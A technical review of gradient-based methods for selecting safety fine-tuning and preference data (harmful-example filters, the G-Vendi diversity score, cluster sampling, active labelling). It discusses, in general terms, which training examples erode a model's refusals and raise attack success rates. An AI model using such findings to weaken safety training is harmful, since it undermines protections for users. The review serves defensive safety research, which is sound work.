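The studies disagree about which examples are dangerous. Bach and colleagues point to short answers, while He and colleagues point to lists and arithmetic. *DataShield* finds that open-ended questions with longer answers do the most harm. In SafeTulu, the removed examples were at least 20% shorter than the rest in six of eleven major subsets, about the same length in four, and 11% longer in one.

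Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the scores are calculated. Gradient length is mathematically biased toward short responses. DataShield's compliance vector is built from pairs of answers, one giving harmful instructions and the other refusing. If the instructions are usually longer than the refusals, the vector will partly represent length, and long answers will score as compliant regardless of their effect. Each method can therefore find damaging examples but give a misleading picture of what they are like.

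The studies also disagree about whether harmful examples can be identified from their text alone. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated least safe raised the model's ASR to 82.5%, slightly above the 79.25% for examples selected with He and colleagues' gradients. Reddy and colleagues found that removing 20% of the data using their language model judge worked little better than removing 20% at random. Llama Guard gives a probability, which can rank every example, whereas the judge's six-point scale left most of Tulu 3 tied. In *DataShield*, Llama Guard both selected the data and judged the fine-tuned models' answers.

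Differences in the data may matter even more. Alpaca and Dolly are small sets of ordinary instructions with almost no safety training, and fine-tuning on them can only leave a model's refusals intact or weaken them. Tulu 3 includes refusals, so a filter can also do harm by removing them. *DataShield* used plain harmful requests, while Reddy and colleagues used attacks designed to get past refusals. A filtered dataset could produce a model that still refuses "How do I build a bomb?" but is vulnerable to an optimised string of tokens.

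The two most successful filters, SafeTulu's and DataShield's, have not been compared directly. Reddy and colleagues compared SafeTulu's filter with only one other gradient method and no hidden-state method, and *DataShield* tested older gradient methods on much smaller datasets. Running both filters on Tulu 3, with the same fraction of data removed, the refusals kept in and a random-removal control, would show whether gradients or hidden states work better for filtering.

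## Measuring diversity with gradients, and what embeddings miss

Filters score each example separately, so a filtered dataset can still contain thousands of examples that teach the same thing. A developer with a small budget also needs to know how varied the whole set is. The usual way to measure this is to compare text embeddings.

Embeddings can overstate how varied a dataset is. Suppose 100 prompts ask for help with 100 different crimes, from forging prescriptions to smuggling ivory, and every response is "I can't help with that." The embeddings are far apart because the topics differ. But the loss covers only the response, so training on any of these examples raises the probability of the same five words. The gradients would probably point in similar directions, though they would not be identical, because they also depend on the prompt.

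Embeddings can also understate variety. Suppose every prompt in a second set is about picking locks. One response refuses to help a burglar, and another explains to a student how a pin tumbler lock works. The embeddings are close together, yet one example trains the model to refuse and the other trains it to help. The second set may be more useful than the first to a developer who wants a model that can tell these cases apart.

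### How to calculate G-Vendi

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed G-Vendi, a diversity score based on gradients. They started from the dot product of two examples' gradients, which TracIn uses to predict how much training on one example helps with the other. If the developer has no target set and any example could turn out to be a target, a training set whose gradients point in many directions should help with more possible targets. They tested this hypothesis experimentally.

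The calculation begins with a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which Jung and colleagues use without any further training. They compute each example's gradient, divide it by its length, and shorten it to 1,024 numbers by random projection. For $n$ examples with compressed gradients $g_1, \dots, g_n$, they then form a similarity matrix with entries

$$K_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{n}$$

Each diagonal entry is about $1/n$, so the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of $K$ add up to about 1. None of them is negative. Each eigenvalue is the share of the gradients' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

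$$\text{G-Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Entropy is low when one direction accounts for nearly everything and high when many directions have equal shares. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of different examples.

| Three training examples | Eigenvalues | G-Vendi |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients identical | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one orthogonal | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.89 |
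| All gradients orthogonal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 |

In the middle case, the two identical gradients share one direction, which gets two-thirds of the total, and the third gradient's direction gets the rest. The entropy is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.637$, and $e^{0.637} \approx 1.89$. The score is below 2 because the two directions have unequal shares.

G-Vendi therefore ranges from 1 to $n$, but the projection also caps it at 1,024, because vectors of 1,024 numbers have at most 1,024 perpendicular directions. Real datasets score far below their size. One set of 50,000 mathematics problems scored about 104, the score it would get if it contained 104 unrelated problems in equal numbers.

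For 100,000 examples, $K$ has ten billion entries, so finding its eigenvalues directly is impractical. Jung and colleagues instead stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$ and use $G^{\top}G/n$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $K$ but only 1,024 rows and columns. The computing time then grows in proportion to the number of examples.

Reversing a gradient does not change the G-Vendi score, because $G^{\top}G$ is a sum of products $g_i g_i^{\top}$ in which the sign cancels. This is convenient for unlabelled preference pairs, because a developer knows their gradients only up to sign. But it means that a refusal and a compliant answer with exactly opposite gradients have a G-Vendi score of 1, the same as two copies of the refusal.

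### A controlled comparison with embeddings

To test whether diversity predicts how well a model learns, Jung and colleagues had to separate diversity from the size and quality of the data. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write 1.5 million mathematics problems and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. Quality should be roughly even because one model wrote everything in the same way. They then drew 300 subsets from these pools. Each mathematics subset had 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, and each language inference subset had 10,000 or 50,000.

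Random subsets of one pool have almost the same diversity, so Jung and colleagues also built some subsets to be more diverse and others to be less diverse. To raise diversity, they sampled more evenly across clusters of similar examples. To lower it, they kept adding examples that resembled those already in the subset. They used each method with gradients and with embeddings, so that the subsets would differ on either measure.

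They trained Llama 3.2 1B on each mathematics subset and DeBERTa-v3-large, an older text-classification model, on each language-inference subset. They tested each model on seven benchmarks that supplied none of the pool's starting examples. To keep easy benchmarks from dominating the average, they divided each accuracy by that of the same model trained on the whole pool. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each diversity measure and this relative performance.

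| Diversity measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| The same formula with embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Average dissimilarity of embeddings | 0.751 | 0.806 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, as labelled by a language model | 0.812 | – |
| Variety of adjacent word pairs | 0.736 | 0.664 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the vectors. The embeddings came from a seven-billion-parameter encoder, fourteen times the size of the model that supplied the gradients. G-Vendi had the higher correlation on both tasks, but its lead in language inference (0.893 to 0.841) is small. If the 300 subsets divide evenly among the five combinations of task and size, each correlation rests on about 60 subsets, and a gap that small could be chance. The gap in mathematics is probably real.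 The paper labels both columns as results for 100,000 examples, although its largest language-inference subsets had 50,000.

Embedding diversity was still a fairly good predictor, so a developer without the compute for gradients could use it instead. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, was a much worse predictor. Higher perplexity was associated with better results in language inference but worse results in mathematics.

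Training on varied subsets of 10,000 mathematics problems often gave better results than training on less varied subsets of 100,000, but only on unseen benchmarks. On test problems from GSM8K and MATH, the two datasets that seeded the pool, the number of examples mattered more than their variety.

The correlation with performance depended on the proxy model. On subsets of 10,000 mathematics problems, it was 0.898 with the original proxy, 0.909 with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, and 0.772 with the base version of Qwen2.5 0.5B, which has had no instruction training. The last figure is close to the 0.754 for embeddings, though the subset sizes differ, so much of the advantage over embeddings may depend on using a proxy that has had instruction training. For safety data, it might also matter whether the proxy has learned to refuse, which this comparison did not test.

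### Two datasets that the scores rank in opposite order

Gradient and embedding diversity usually rise together, so Jung and colleagues built two datasets on which the two measures should diverge. Each consists of 100,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote from a few sample problems and a persona, a short description of the person the problem is for. *DiverseReason* used 10,000 sample problems and only 100 personas, so its solution methods vary more than its topics. *DiversePersona* used 100 sample problems and 10,000 personas, so it has many topics but few kinds of reasoning. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the smaller size.

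| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Relative performance, 10,000 examples | 54.8 ± 3.5 | 38.2 ± 8.0 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 ± 1.1 | 51.9 ± 1.2 |
| Embedding diversity | 22.0 ± 0.9 | 24.5 ± 0.5 |
| Relative performance, 50,000 examples | 63.5 | 42.1 |
| G-Vendi | 103.6 | about 88 |
| Embedding diversity | 30.8 | 31.2 |

At both sizes, G-Vendi was higher for the dataset that produced the better model. Embedding diversity was higher for the dataset that produced the worse model, but the difference was clear only at 10,000 examples. At 50,000, the two embedding scores differed by less than one standard deviation, so embedding diversity did not distinguish two datasets with very different effects.

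Although this is one pair of datasets, built to be extreme, a developer who asks a language model for safety data could easily produce something like DiversePersona. Prompting the model to write the same refusal for a nurse, a truck driver and a retired judge would increase embedding diversity, but a model trained on the results might learn little more than it would from the first version alone.

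### Shared reasoning or shared phrasing

Examples from the same study help explain what the gradients reflect. One problem asks how many Pokémon cards three children have, given that the second has two more than the first and the third has three times as many as the second. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is another problem about Pokémon cards, but its nearest neighbour by gradient is a problem about lemons that also builds up a total through a chain of comparisons. For a problem about coins in a piggy bank, the nearest neighbour by embedding is another piggy bank problem. The nearest by gradient is a problem about stocks and bonds, whose solution also begins by defining a variable.

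Jung and colleagues conclude that gradient similarity captures how a problem is solved, but the solutions also share phrasing. The solutions to the card and lemon problems open with nearly the same words about working step by step from the information given. In another pair, both solutions start with "Given" and then use "we can calculate". Since the gradient comes from predicting the words of the response, a stock opening could account for part of the similarity. Jung and colleagues also chose which clusters to print based on how easy they were to interpret, and say that many others were not easy to interpret.

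The distinction may not matter much for mathematics, because a solution's opening often indicates its method, but it could matter a great deal for safety data. Two refusals can both begin with "I'm sorry" when one responds to a request for malware and the other to someone at risk of suicide, who needs a different kind of answer after the first sentence. Rewriting the openings of a set of refusals without changing the decisions would show how much of their gradient diversity comes from phrasing.

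### What the correlation cannot show about safety

Accuracy on mathematics problems can rise without any obvious downside, whereas safety training has to limit two opposing errors. A very varied set of refusals might lower ASR on many kinds of harmful request but also teach the model to refuse many kinds of harmless ones. G-Vendi does not account for this, because a high score shows only that the examples push the model in many directions, some of which could be towards over-refusal.

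Data quality is another obstacle. Jung and colleagues warn that the correlation appears only when quality is held constant, and that G-Vendi alone cannot compare two datasets from different sources. Safety pools often mix human-written refusals, synthetic refusals and logs of jailbroken chats. If the logs are more varied than the refusals, adding them would raise the G-Vendi score and could make the model less safe.

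The correlation also covers subsets that Jung and colleagues deliberately made repetitive or varied. Ordinary random samples from one pool would have almost the same G-Vendi score, so a developer comparing them could predict little from it. The strong correlation shows that large differences in diversity matter for reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that small ones do.

Safety fine-tuning may sometimes need very little diversity. Guo and colleagues brought the ASR of two damaged models back to 0% by training on ten safety examples, which can have a G-Vendi of at most 10. Diversity probably matters more for teaching a model distinctions it never had than for restoring refusals it has stopped using.

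### Sampling from gradient clusters

A developer can't calculate G-Vendi for every possible subset, so practical methods build a varied subset in other ways. The most common is to group candidates with similar gradients into clusters and take examples from each.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2025) do this in *TAGCOS*. They compute gradients much as LESS does, with a warmup run and an adjustment for Adam, then divide the pool into 100 clusters and select examples from each in proportion to its size. Within a cluster, they use a greedy procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit to find examples whose weighted gradients add up to the cluster's average gradient. Each step adds the example that best accounts for the remaining part of the average, then recalculates the weights. A second copy of an example adds almost nothing to the match, so the procedure tends to skip duplicates.

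They selected 5% of about 1.07 million instruction examples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. The table shows the model's average score on TydiQA, MMLU and BBH for different vectors and two ways of choosing examples within clusters. The model trained on a random 5% scored 46.8.

| Vectors | Nearest to the cluster centre | Matching the cluster's average |
|---|---|---|
| BERT embeddings | 45.7 | 46.9 |
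| Llama vectors | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Gradients | 43.0 | 48.4 |

With the simpler rule, gradients gave the worst subset, far below random selection. The loss came from TydiQA, which covers nine languages. The score there fell from 52.1 with random data to 38.8. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected subset contained too much English. A safety developer using the same rule could end up with hardly any refusals in other languages, even though the method is supposed to promote variety.

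With matching, gradients gave the best subset, but their lead is uncertain. The paper prints an average of 46.1 for Llama vectors, but the three scores it lists average 47.4. One of those scores is identical to the corresponding score for gradients, so a copying error seems likely. Zhang and colleagues' average also varied with the number of clusters, from 46.5 with 20 clusters to 48.4 with 100. That range is wider than the gap between their method and random selection.

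*G-DIG* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing translation data, instead sorts examples into 512 clusters by gradient and samples evenly from the clusters. Before clustering, it keeps only examples that, according to influence functions, would lower the loss on every one of 256 translations revised by professionals.

The diversity step helped most when few examples were selected. With 1,000 examples for translating Chinese into English, it raised BLEU, a score based on matching word sequences, by 2.2 points on one of the two test sets. The benefit disappeared above 4,000 to 8,000 examples, which Pan and colleagues attribute to large sets already being varied. A diversity step that used BERT embeddings instead of gradients was little better than no diversity step. With 1,000 examples, the gradient version scored 1.9 BLEU points higher than the embedding version.

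These two rules can select very different safety data. Suppose a pool has 900 stock refusals with nearly identical gradients and 100 careful partial answers that form a second cluster. With a budget of 100, proportional sampling selects 90 stock refusals and 10 partial answers, while even sampling selects 50 of each. Proportional sampling preserves the pool's balance, which is sensible if that balance is right. Even sampling selects more examples of rare kinds, including rare mistakes.

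### Generating data for sparse clusters

If the pool contains too few examples of some kind, selection can't supply more. Jung and colleagues therefore use gradient clusters to decide which newly generated examples to keep. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, repeats three steps:

1. Sort the existing examples into clusters by gradient, with one cluster for every 100 examples.
2. Show a language model five existing examples and ask it to write new ones.
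3. Keep a new example only if it falls in the half of the clusters with the fewest members.

The 94,000 starting mathematics problems therefore form about 940 clusters, and only the 470 smallest can receive new examples in the first round. Over many rounds, the method produced about a million problems with solutions. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 75.3 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 72.8 for a well-known model of the same size trained on solutions from a much larger model. The two training sets differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

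A better test compares ways of generating the data. With ordinary prompting or personas, performance stopped improving somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. With Prismatic Synthesis, it kept improving beyond 100,000. Below 5,000 examples, however, personas gave the best results. A safety developer with only a few thousand examples may therefore gain more from varying the users and settings than from filling sparse clusters. The translation results suggest the opposite, because gradient clusters helped there only at small data budgets, so the best choice for a small safety set is still an open question.

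### Optimising the score directly

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) skip the clusters and maximise G-Vendi itself in *Spokes*, a method for choosing pretraining data. They give each document a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and use them in the similarity matrix:

$$K(w)_{ij} = \sqrt{w_i w_j}\, \cos(g_i, g_j)$$

Equal weights give the ordinary G-Vendi. The method repeatedly multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how much increasing that weight would raise the score, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It usually needs fewer than 20 rounds, then keeps the documents with the highest weights. An optional term also rewards high average quality, as measured by a classifier that rates documents for educational value.

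Keeping the examples with the highest weights is a shortcut that can fail. Suppose the gradients in the pool of 900 stock refusals and 100 partial answers are identical within each group and orthogonal between groups. The score is highest when each group has half the total weight, so each partial answer gets nine times the weight of a refusal. The top 100 examples are then all partial answers, and their G-Vendi is 1.

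This did not happen on web text. A random sample of 500,000 documents scored 315 out of a possible 1,024, and the 500,000 with the highest weights scored about 804. Removing near-duplicates by embedding similarity raised the score by only 7. When Lee and colleagues optimised embedding diversity in the same way, it increased much less. They take this as a sign that gradients contain finer distinctions than embeddings do.

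They then trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They selected half of each of two pools, DCLM and the less heavily filtered FineWeb, and averaged accuracy over ten benchmarks.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
| Embedding-based deduplication | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Quality only | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
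| Quality and diversity | 54.0 | 46.5 |

A very large increase in diversity improved accuracy by only about half a point. On FineWeb, this average includes a gain of 6.9 points on one benchmark and a loss of 6.6 on another. The paper reports no spread across training runs, so half a point could easily be noise. Combining diversity with quality gave larger gains on both pools, which suggests that diversity is more useful for choosing among good examples than as a goal in itself. These results come from pretraining on web pages, and fine-tuning a model to refuse may work differently.

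### Interactions within a group of examples

In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) study diversity through the interactions between examples. Adding up individual scores ignores these interactions, and the paper examines when this matters most. They measure a group's true effect by taking one training step on the whole group and recording the change in loss on 128 reference examples. They compare this with the average change from separate steps on each member.

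Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls how readily a model refuses, the reference loss is $\theta^2/2$, and the model is at the ideal point, $\theta = 0$. A step on one example would move $\theta$ to 1 and make the model refuse too much, while a step on another would move it to −1 and make it comply too much. Each step alone raises the loss by 0.5, so the average individual effect is 0.5. But a step on both examples together averages their gradients, which cancel, so $\theta$ stays at 0 and the loss doesn't change.

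For plain gradient descent, Jiao and Xiong prove that the difference between the two estimates for a group $G$ is at most

$$\frac{\beta \eta^2}{2}\, \sigma_G^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ limits the curvature of the reference loss, and $\sigma_G^2$ is the average squared distance between the members' gradients and their mean. In the example, all three equal 1, so the limit is 0.5 and the actual difference reaches it.

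They tested this on rephrased web text and synthetic reasoning tasks, building groups with nearly equal average individual scores but very different mixes of topics. The Spearman correlation between gradient diversity and the difference between the two estimates was 0.58 to 0.63 in every setting. The correlation was at most 0.48 for embedding diversity and at most 0.57 for a measure of how well the texts compress together. Gradient diversity was therefore the most reliable sign that individual scores would give a wrong estimate for a group.

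This differs from claiming that diverse groups are better. Jiao and Xiong also use a different measure from G-Vendi, one minus the average cosine similarity between members. By this measure, the two opposing examples above are as diverse as any pair can be, whereas their G-Vendi is 1. The cosine measure would therefore be better for finding contradictions in a safety dataset.

One of their results does hint that gradient diversity is useful. When they measured the true effect of only the 20% of groups with the most diverse gradients, and estimated the rest, they recovered 75% of the best tenth of groups, compared with 20% when they measured a random 20%. The best groups seem to be mostly among the most diverse, at least when individual scores are nearly equal. When they computed gradients for only a tenth of each group's members, they still recovered 69%.

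Choosing data by the true group effect gave better models on average than choosing by individual scores. For pretraining with groups of 5,120 examples, the average over eight benchmarks was 32.0, compared with 31.2 for individual scores. Nearly all of the difference came from one reading-comprehension test, where the score rose from 10.3 to 16.2.

Jiao and Xiong also tested GREATS, which combines usefulness and diversity in one rule. It scores each candidate by its gradient's dot product with the reference gradient, then subtracts a penalty that grows as the candidate's gradient aligns with those of the examples already chosen. Ranking by gradient similarity alone produced groups with a higher measured effect but less diversity, and the resulting models did worse on tasks that require writing an answer. For safety data, such a rule would still compare candidates with a target set of refusals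 and helpful answers, which G-Vendi does not do.

### Noisy examples and useless directions

Mistakes in the data can raise a diversity score. Suppose 100 examples divide evenly among five useful behaviours, with identical gradients within each behaviour and orthogonal gradients between them. Their G-Vendi is 5. If two examples of each behaviour, a tenth of the data, instead have garbled responses, and each garbled response has a gradient orthogonal to all the others, then the five useful directions have shares of 0.18 each and the ten garbled ones have 0.01 each. G-Vendi rises by almost half, to 7.4.

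Wrong labels can also leave the score unchanged. If a mislabelled example's gradient is exactly opposite to the correct one, G-Vendi stays at 5 however many labels are wrong. Normalisation makes errors harder to spot too, because an answer to which the model assigns very low probability tends to have a long gradient, and dividing by the length removes this sign of a possible error.

None of these studies tested how the score responds to deliberately corrupted examples, but most include a safeguard against low-quality examples. Prismatic Synthesis keeps a mathematics problem only if at least two of three generated solutions agree on the answer. G-DIG filters for quality before it clusters, and Spokes works best with its quality term. A comparable check is harder to design for safety data, because three copies of a model may agree on a wrong response, such as refusing a harmless question about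 household bleach.

Even correct examples can add gradient directions unrelated to safety. Suppose a developer is choosing 100 examples from a pool of refusals, recipes, Python functions and Latin translations. The recipes and translations may well have gradients almost orthogonal to those of the refusals, so maximising G-Vendi would fill much of the selection with them. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem because each of their pools covered a single task. Their argument also assumes that every possible target is equally likely, which is not true for a developer who cares specifically about harmful requests.

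Jung and colleagues suggest measuring diversity relative to a target as future work. In a simple version for safety, the developer would shortlist candidates whose gradients resemble those of a target set with both refusals and helpful answers. They would then remove doubtful responses by hand or with a classifier before spreading the selection budget across gradient clusters. Comparing this with a random draw from the same shortlist, on both ASR and over-refusal, would show whether the diversity step helps.

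## Choosing safety examples for human labelling

A loss gradient depends on the response or label that the model should learn, which doesn't exist until an annotator supplies it. For the request "How do I get into a locked phone?", the gradients of a refusal and an explanation could point in nearly opposite directions. The annotator decides which response is right, so the developer doesn't have the gradient when choosing which requests to send for labelling.

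### Gradients from predicted labels

Active learning is the study of how to choose which examples to label. In *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed BADGE, a method for classifiers that uses gradients to choose examples before their labels are known. It treats the model's most likely label as the true one and computes the gradient for the last layer's weights only.

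Suppose a classifier sorts requests into harmful, borderline and harmless. It gives the labels probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$, and its last layer receives a hidden state $h$. If the true label is $y$, the squared length of the last-layer gradient is

$$\lVert g_y \rVert^2 = \Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y\Big) \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The label affects only the term $-2p_y$, so the most likely label gives the shortest gradient. BADGE uses that label, so its gradient is never longer than the one the annotator's label would give. The invented requests below have hidden states of length 1.

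| Probabilities (harmful, borderline, harmless) | Squared length, predicted label | Squared length if the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.95 | 0.0038 | 1.86 |

BADGE is much more likely to select the request the classifier is uncertain about, because its gradient is ten times as long as that of the other request. But if the other request is a new kind of jailbreak that the classifier wrongly classifies as harmless, the gradient for its correct label is the longer of the two. BADGE tends to miss these confident mistakes, which are among the examples a safety developer would most want labelled.

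BADGE builds a batch by repeatedly sampling an example with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. This favours long gradients in new directions. If fifty uncertain requests are paraphrases of each other, BADGE is unlikely to pick the others once it has picked one.

Ash and colleagues ran 231 experiments on image and tabular data, with seven selection methods, three types of network and batches of 100 to 10,000 labels. BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative. Coreset, which picks examples with widely separated hidden states, often did worse than random selection on complex data unless the network was convolutional, a design suited to images. BADGE also uses the hidden state, since its gradient is the hidden state multiplied by numbers that depend on the predicted probabilities. Its advantage over Coreset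 may therefore come from including the model's uncertainty, or from the different sampling rule.

BADGE's substitution is harder to justify when annotators write whole responses. If the model currently explains how to break into the phone, a gradient computed from its own answer represents training toward more compliance, but the annotator may write a refusal. Preference pairs are easier to handle because both responses already exist and only the annotator's preference is missing.

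### The gradient of an unlabelled preference pair

The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how much more the model has come to favour the chosen response over the rejected one, compared with its frozen copy. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The frozen copy does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $\Delta$ is $g_w - g_l$. The chain rule then gives

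$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split into a scalar weight and a difference of gradients to calculate the influence of a preference pair.

The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. At the start of training, $\Delta = 0$ and the weight is 0.5. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 4, the weight is about 0.018, so the gradient is about 28 times shorter than at the start for the same difference $g_w - g_l$. If the model ranks the pair backwards and $\beta\Delta = -4$, the weight is about 0.98.

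Normalising the gradient cancels this weight. A pair the model has already learned and a pair it ranks in the wrong order can then have identical features, even though training on the first would barely change the model. Bach and colleagues' safety filter selects examples by gradient length, so it could not work with normalised gradients, which all have the same length.

Swapping the labels exchanges $g_w$ and $g_l$ and changes the sign of $\Delta$. This reverses the gradient's direction and changes the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ to $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. Normalisation removes this factor, so only the reversal remains. A developer can therefore guess the label of each unlabelled pair and compute a normalised gradient that is correct up to sign.

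Guessing a pair's labels wrong reverses its gradient, which does not change G-Vendi. For example, if the gradients of two pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues of their similarity matrix are 0.8 and 0.2, and G-Vendi is 1.65. Swapping one pair's labels changes the cosine similarity to −0.6 but leaves the eigenvalues and G-Vendi unchanged.

A developer can therefore calculate this kind of diversity before paying for any labels. The sign of a pair's similarity to a target set depends on its label, so a wrong guess at the label makes a pair that would help with a target refusal appear to harm it. The developer can still use the absolute value to find pairs that strongly affect the target in either direction.

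This result is derived algebraically, so it is not experimental evidence that diverse pairs make a model safer. It also holds only for plain gradients from a fixed model. LESS adds past momentum to each gradient before normalising, so swapping a label no longer exactly reverses the pair's features. The result also assumes that annotators choose one of the two responses, because a tie or a rewritten answer would change the gradient in other ways.

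### Rules for choosing which pairs to label

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements that reveal the most about unknown parameters. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply this theory to reward models, which learn from preference pairs to score responses. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the final-layer features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $\hat p_i$ the model's estimated probability that the annotator will prefer the first. Their D-optimal rule chooses the set $C$ that maximises

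$$\det\left(\sum_{i \in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}\right)$$

The determinant is large when the differences are long and point in many directions. Neither $d_i d_i^{\top}$ nor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ depends on the label, because switching the label only reverses $d_i$ and exchanges $\hat p_i$ with $1-\hat p_i$.

The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ restores some of the information that normalising removes. It is 0.25 when the model has no preference and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. In DPO, the gradient's weight, apart from $\beta$, is $1-p$ if the annotator agrees with the model's preference and $p$ otherwise, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to agreement. If that probability is accurate, the average squared weight is

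$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The rule therefore weights each unlabelled pair by how strongly labelling it should affect the model on average. Like BADGE, it works badly if the model is confident and wrong.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Two rules from classical experimental design gave the best and most stable results. The reward is a linear function of the final-layer features, so $d_i$ is both a difference of hidden states and the gradient of the reward difference with respect to the last layer's weights. The comparison therefore can't show whether hidden states or gradients work better.

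Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients from the language model itself. For each unlabelled pair, they subtract one response's gradient from the other's, using LoRA gradients that they have normalised and projected to 8,192 numbers. They then select the pair whose difference $d$ has the highest score:

$$\sqrt{d^{\top} V^{-1} d}$$

The matrix $V$ adds up $d d^{\top}$ over the pairs already selected, so directions that those pairs cover count for less. For example, if $V$ starts as the identity matrix, picking a pair with difference (1, 0) lowers the score of another pair with the same difference from 1 to 0.71, while a pair with difference (0, 1) still scores 1. A pair with difference (−1, 0) also scores 0.71, because the order of the responses doesn't affect the score.

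In each round, Lin and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, generated three responses to each and selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. They tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summarising Reddit posts and answering long-form questions. They report higher average rewards than with random selection or two other active methods, although in one setting the methods performed similarly by the last round. A reward model replaced the human annotators and also scored the final responses, so the study shows that ActiveDPO learns that model's preferences efficiently. The study did not test whether ActiveDPO would learn people's judgements about safety as efficiently.

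Normalising the gradients improved results on question answering and made little difference on summarisation. The length bias may run in the opposite direction from that in LESS. LESS averages the loss over a response's tokens, which tends to give long responses small gradients, whereas DPO sums the log-probabilities, which can give them large ones. Lin and colleagues describe the bias in opposite directions in different parts of their paper.

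Active selection can also work without gradients. To choose examples, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined the model's uncertainty about its responses with its certainty about which response is better. They reported faster learning and better final performance. But Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a rule of this kind with feedback on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, and found little consistent advantage over random selection. The rule made each round of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

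Active selection sometimes made training more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points in one setting, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

These results are evidence against only one rule for choosing pairs. The rule first chooses the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then keeps the pairs for which the model predicts a large difference in reward. The D-optimal rule gives these pairs the least weight. Oh and colleagues did not test BADGE or any other diversity-based method, so their results are not evidence against gradient diversity. Language models supplied their labels.

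### Selecting from pairs that already have labels

Once the pairs are labelled, a developer can estimate whether each one helps or harms performance on a separate validation set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They calculated each pair's influence as the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient of 3,000 validation pairs, then sorted the training pairs by influence into three equal groups.

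Zhang, Wang and colleagues continued training two small models on each group, and the middle group gave the best results. The low-influence pairs made the models worse at telling good responses from bad ones in a test set. The high-influence pairs helped at first, but the test loss later rose, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to an imperfect validation set. If safety data behaves the same way, keeping only the pairs most similar to a few target refusals could make the model overfit to those refusals.

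Scoring the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model on an H100. A substitute that uses only forward passes took five minutes. It combines the model's current preference margin on a pair with the difference in loss between the model and a copy trained on the validation set. In the main experiments, training on the 50% to 64% of the data selected this way improved win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it.

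Influence can also help find wrong labels, which G-Vendi cannot detect. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy, and reports stronger reward models after filtering with approximate influence functions. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) adapts influence scores to supervised fine-tuning, reward models and DPO to trace how preference training changes a model's trustworthiness.

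In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) select safety pairs using hidden states instead of gradients. They represent each pair by the difference between its two responses' average final-layer activations. They leave out the DPO weight because it affects only the gradient's length. They find the 50 directions that account for most of the variation in their largest dataset, then add directions specific to each of four smaller ones. A pair's features are its squared projections onto these directions, with less weight for unusual pairs in the smaller datasets. A greedy rule selects pairs whose features are large and differ from those of pairs already selected.

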